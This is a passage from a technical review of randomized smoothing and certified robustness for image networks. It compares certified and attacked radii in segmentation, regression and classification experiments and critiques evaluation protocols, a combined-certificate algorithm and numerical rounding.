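where $\eta_j$ is the noise of copy j, and then to apply a segmentation loss to $\bar{p}_\omega$. Averaging before computing the loss matters. If most copies already give a pixel the wrong class, the pixel is lost, and the attack should spend its budget elsewhere. A loss computed on each copy separately would keep pushing on the few copies that are still right.

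The search can reuse the same noise at every step, which makes the gradients less erratic. The final score must use fresh noise, because a perturbation may be tuned to the noise used in the search and have little effect under other noise. The final score should also use the plain majority vote without abstentions.

This takes a lot of computation. On the graphics card that Fischer and colleagues used, one run of the network on a full-size street scene takes roughly half a second. A gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass, or about three times as much computation. An attack with 300 steps and 100 copies per step would take around 14 hours per image, and one with ten copies per step about an hour and a half. Fischer and colleagues' results tables for street scenes list certified scores but no accuracy under attack. One of their illustrations shows a perturbed street scene on which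 an ordinary network fails while the smoothed model labels it correctly or abstains, but a single image is little evidence about the worst case.

In their regression experiment, Zhang and Frank do attack the smoothed model itself. They estimate the clean prediction from 50,000 noisy copies of the image. Each attack step uses 2,000 copies with a fixed set of noise patterns, and they restart the search five times. For each image, they look for the largest perturbation size at which the attack fails to move the prediction by more than 10 degrees. Testing one size takes about a million runs of the network, which is feasible for 28-by-28-pixel images.

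### Certified and attacked radii in regression

On the 82 of 100 rotated digits where an attack succeeded, the attacked radius was on average 3.41 times the certified radius (median 3.48). The mean certified radius was 0.146 and the mean attacked radius 0.504. On the other 18 images, no attack succeeded up to a size of 5.0, the largest that Zhang and Frank tried. The mean certified radius over all 100 images was 0.156, so including those 18 would raise the mean ratio to about seven or more. The network may be very stable on those images, or the search may have failed.

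Sampling probably explains little of this ratio. In a separate test, a network estimated age from one face photograph, and the certified radius with 500 copies was within 1.8% of its value with 10,000. However, a single average is much easier to estimate than a million pixel votes with a correction for multiple testing. The rest of the ratio comes from the proof and the attack, in unknown proportions. The proof allows for the worst function that fits the measured statistics, and a trained network is unlikely to be that function.

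A weak attack misses small damaging perturbations, so it overestimates the true radius and makes the certificate look looser than it is. Zhang and Frank mistakenly write that it would underestimate the radius. The ratio of 3.4 is therefore an upper estimate of the slack in the proof for those 82 images, apart from errors in estimating the averages.

The certificate and the attack also average the angle differently. The certificate uses the ordinary mean, while the attack uses a circular mean, in which −175 and 175 degrees average to 180. The two means agree when the outputs lie close together but can differ widely when the outputs are spread out, so on such images the certificate and the attack apply to slightly different predictors.

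### Gains in both kinds of robustness in classification

HyCAS, an image classifier by Dhar and colleagues, combines Lipschitz limits with random noise inside the network. They say in one place that certified robustness and robustness under attack trade off, and in another that the two rise together. Their evidence for the trade-off is a plot in which accuracy falls as the certified radius and the attack budget grow. But no model's accuracy under a worst-case attack can rise as the budget grows, so the falling curve is not evidence that improving one kind of robustness reduces the other.

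In a second, more informative experiment, Dhar and colleagues added the components of HyCAS one at a time to a CIFAR-10 classifier smoothed with σ = 0.5.

| Model | Certified accuracy, l2 budget 0.75 | Accuracy under PGD, l-infinity budget 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only | 32.4% | 57.5% | 25.1 |
| + limits on the convolution weights | 36.9% | 61.2% | 24.3 |
| + random projections | 40.2% | 64.8% | 24.6 |
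| + frequency filter | 42.3% | 66.7% | 24.4 |
| + attention noise | 44.3% | 70.1% | 25.8 |

The certified and attacked scores both rise with every component. Dhar and colleagues write that the last component closes the gap between them, but the gap is slightly larger at the end than at the start. The gap is also a poor measure of how loose the certificate is, because the certified l2 radius of 0.75 covers only part of the attacker's l-infinity budget. The two scores may not come from the same weights, since the paper describes training with Gaussian noise for the certified results and adversarial training for the attacked ones.

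The attacks may also be weak, because they hold the network's internal noise fixed while they search for a perturbation, but the network draws new noise when it labels the attacked image. Dhar and colleagues note that attacks that average over internal noise have often broken randomized defences. Repeating the last column with such an attack would show how much of the 12.6-point gain in attacked accuracy is real.

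### An attacked score below the certificate

If the attacked score is below the certified one, at least one of them contains an error. The simplest cause is a mismatch between the two protocols, such as a larger budget for the attack or new abstentions scored as errors.

A sampled certificate may also have failed by chance, and its confidence level determines how often to expect this. At 99.9% confidence per image, two or more failures among 100 images would happen only about once in 200 experiments, so they suggest a mistake. At 95% confidence, two failures would not be unusual. In the regression experiment, the certified radius exceeded the attacked radius on two of the 100 images, by factors of 2.6 and 1.5. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error and compare the 2% with the 5% that their confidence level allows.

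The 2% is only a minimum, because an attack exposes a false certificate only if it finds a perturbation smaller than the certified radius. The attacked radii were typically more than three times as large as the certified ones, so a certificate that is slightly too large would go unnoticed. The confidence intervals are also approximate, because they assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which is exactly true only with an unlimited number of copies. Zhang and Frank state this limitation and report that the approximation works well with 10,000 or more copies.

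Other failures lie in the algorithm. The published pseudocode for HyCAS computes one radius for a majority vote over noisy copies and another from the margin between the logits, then returns the label with the larger radius. If the vote gives "bus" with a radius of 0.5 and the margin gives "truck" with a radius of 0.3, the algorithm returns "bus" with a certified radius of 0.5. But a perturbation of size 0.2 may reduce the radius for "bus" to 0.3 and raise the one for "truck" to 0.5, so that the algorithm returns "truck". The combined certificate can therefore be false even when each radius is correct for its own predictor. Reporting the two radii separately, as the accompanying text describes, avoids the problem.

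Rounding can invalidate a proof that is correct on paper, and joint certificates for segmentation are sensitive to it because they depend on very small margins. Between budgets of 0.1 and 0.17, the Cityscapes network of Massena and colleagues loses 4.46 points of certified accuracy, or about 47,000 pixels per image. The squared budget grows by 0.0189 over the same range, so these pixels have a typical radius of about 0.0006 and, with L = 1, a margin of about 0.0009. In 16-bit arithmetic, often used to speed up networks, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.00098 apart, so rounding alone could produce a logit margin of that size.

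With 32-bit arithmetic, the spacing near 1 is about 8,000 times finer, so the margins are safe from this effect. Rounding can still affect the sum of the squared radii. Near a squared budget of 0.01, 32-bit numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and each addition can be wrong by half of that. Over a million pixels, the errors could in the worst case add up to about 5% of the squared budget, although most of them would normally cancel. Computing the sum in 64-bit arithmetic makes this error negligible with almost no extra computation.

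Smoothing has a subtler version of the problem. Its proof assumes that noisy copies of two nearby images are hard to tell apart. On a computer, the last digits of a pixel plus its noise can carry information about the original value, which a base model could use to tell the copies apart. A trained segmentation network is unlikely to do this, but the theorem covers every possible base model. An evaluator who needs a strict guarantee can draw the noise so that all noisy values lie on one fixed grid, and account for the resulting change to the noise distribution in the proof.
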